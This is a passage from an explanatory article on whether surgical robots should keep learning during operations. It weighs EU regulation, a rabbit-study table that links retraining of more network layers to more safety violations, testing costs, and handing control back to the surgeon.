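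Europe's rules fit learning devices less well. Gumbs and colleagues argue that the EU's Medical Device Regulation was written for devices that stay the same once certified and can't govern software that changes after approval. They want continuous monitoring that automatically suspends a device if its performance drops below a set level. All three belong to a French-led initiative that promotes its own scheme for operating theatres, so they have a reason to emphasize the regulation's shortcomings. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, does have a provision similar to the American plan. Changes that a maker specifies before a high-risk learning system's first assessment don't later count as a substantial modification.

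### Whether a surgical robot should learn during an operation

The strictest view is that a surgical robot should never learn while it is in use. Shneiderman's argument about rehearsing for emergencies applies especially strongly to surgery. So does the lesson of the coffee-carrying arm, because correcting the robot's behaviour in one situation may also change how it behaves at the next artery.

Simulations from the rabbit study give this view some unexpected support. The researchers retrained different amounts of the network that processes the camera image and ran each version 16 times. A run counted as a violation if the robot pushed an instrument's shaft more than 10 millimetres from the point where it entered the body.

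| Layers retrained | Average error on recordings | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

As more layers were retrained, the policy matched the surgeons' recordings more closely but did something dangerous more often. A robot that checked its own learning by its error against those recordings would have recorded an improvement. Sixteen runs are too few to trust small differences, but the rise in dangerous behavior from 6% to 69% is hard to attribute to chance.

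Engineers can test behaviour instead, but this takes time. To be 95% confident that violations happen in fewer than one run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a violation. At 15 seconds each, that is 12.5 hours of simulated surgery. Engineers can run many simulations at once, but they would also need an accurate model of the patient being operated on.

Supporters of controlled learning reply that a frozen robot is not a safe default, because patients differ and equipment changes. The phase-recognition software, for example, was frozen and failed when used with a different endoscope. A single robot also changes over time. While Nelson and colleagues ran their tests, the instruments' cables wore and the team had to replace cameras. An older type of policy did worse than in its original published results, while GR00T-H still completed a quarter of its attempts to stitch a silicone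 pad. The researchers hadn't set out to study wear, so this only suggests that broader training helps.

SRT-H also proposes that robots learn from the moments when a surgeon steps in. These interventions are good data because they show exactly where the policy falls short. Live operations seem essential for collecting such data. Once Yee and colleagues had all their recordings from live rabbits, earlier training on dead tissue made almost no difference.

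Still, most of this supports learning between operations. A frozen policy can adapt to what it sees, and SRT-H recovered from missed grasps without changing any parameters during the operation. If the anatomy is too unfamiliar for the policy to handle, one patient provides very little data to learn from, and a surgeon with years of training is present. The robot should stop and give her control while the tissue is still intact.

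For that, it needs to signal how unfamiliar the situation is. The surgeon who operated on the rabbits had a basic version of this. Before handing over control, she could check whether six measurements of the instruments' starting positions were within the range in the training recordings. All six were in range for one of the successful operations, and four of the six were for the other two. The policy evidently tolerates some starting positions outside that range, but three operations are too few to show how much.

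Small adjustments within limits that engineers have tested in advance are a reasonable exception. For example, a robot could learn the rhythm of a patient's breathing and move its instruments in time with it. Any change that could alter where the robot cuts should wait until the operation is over and go through the same tests as any other update. The next patient would then benefit from what the robot learned, and the surgeon could read what had changed before operating.
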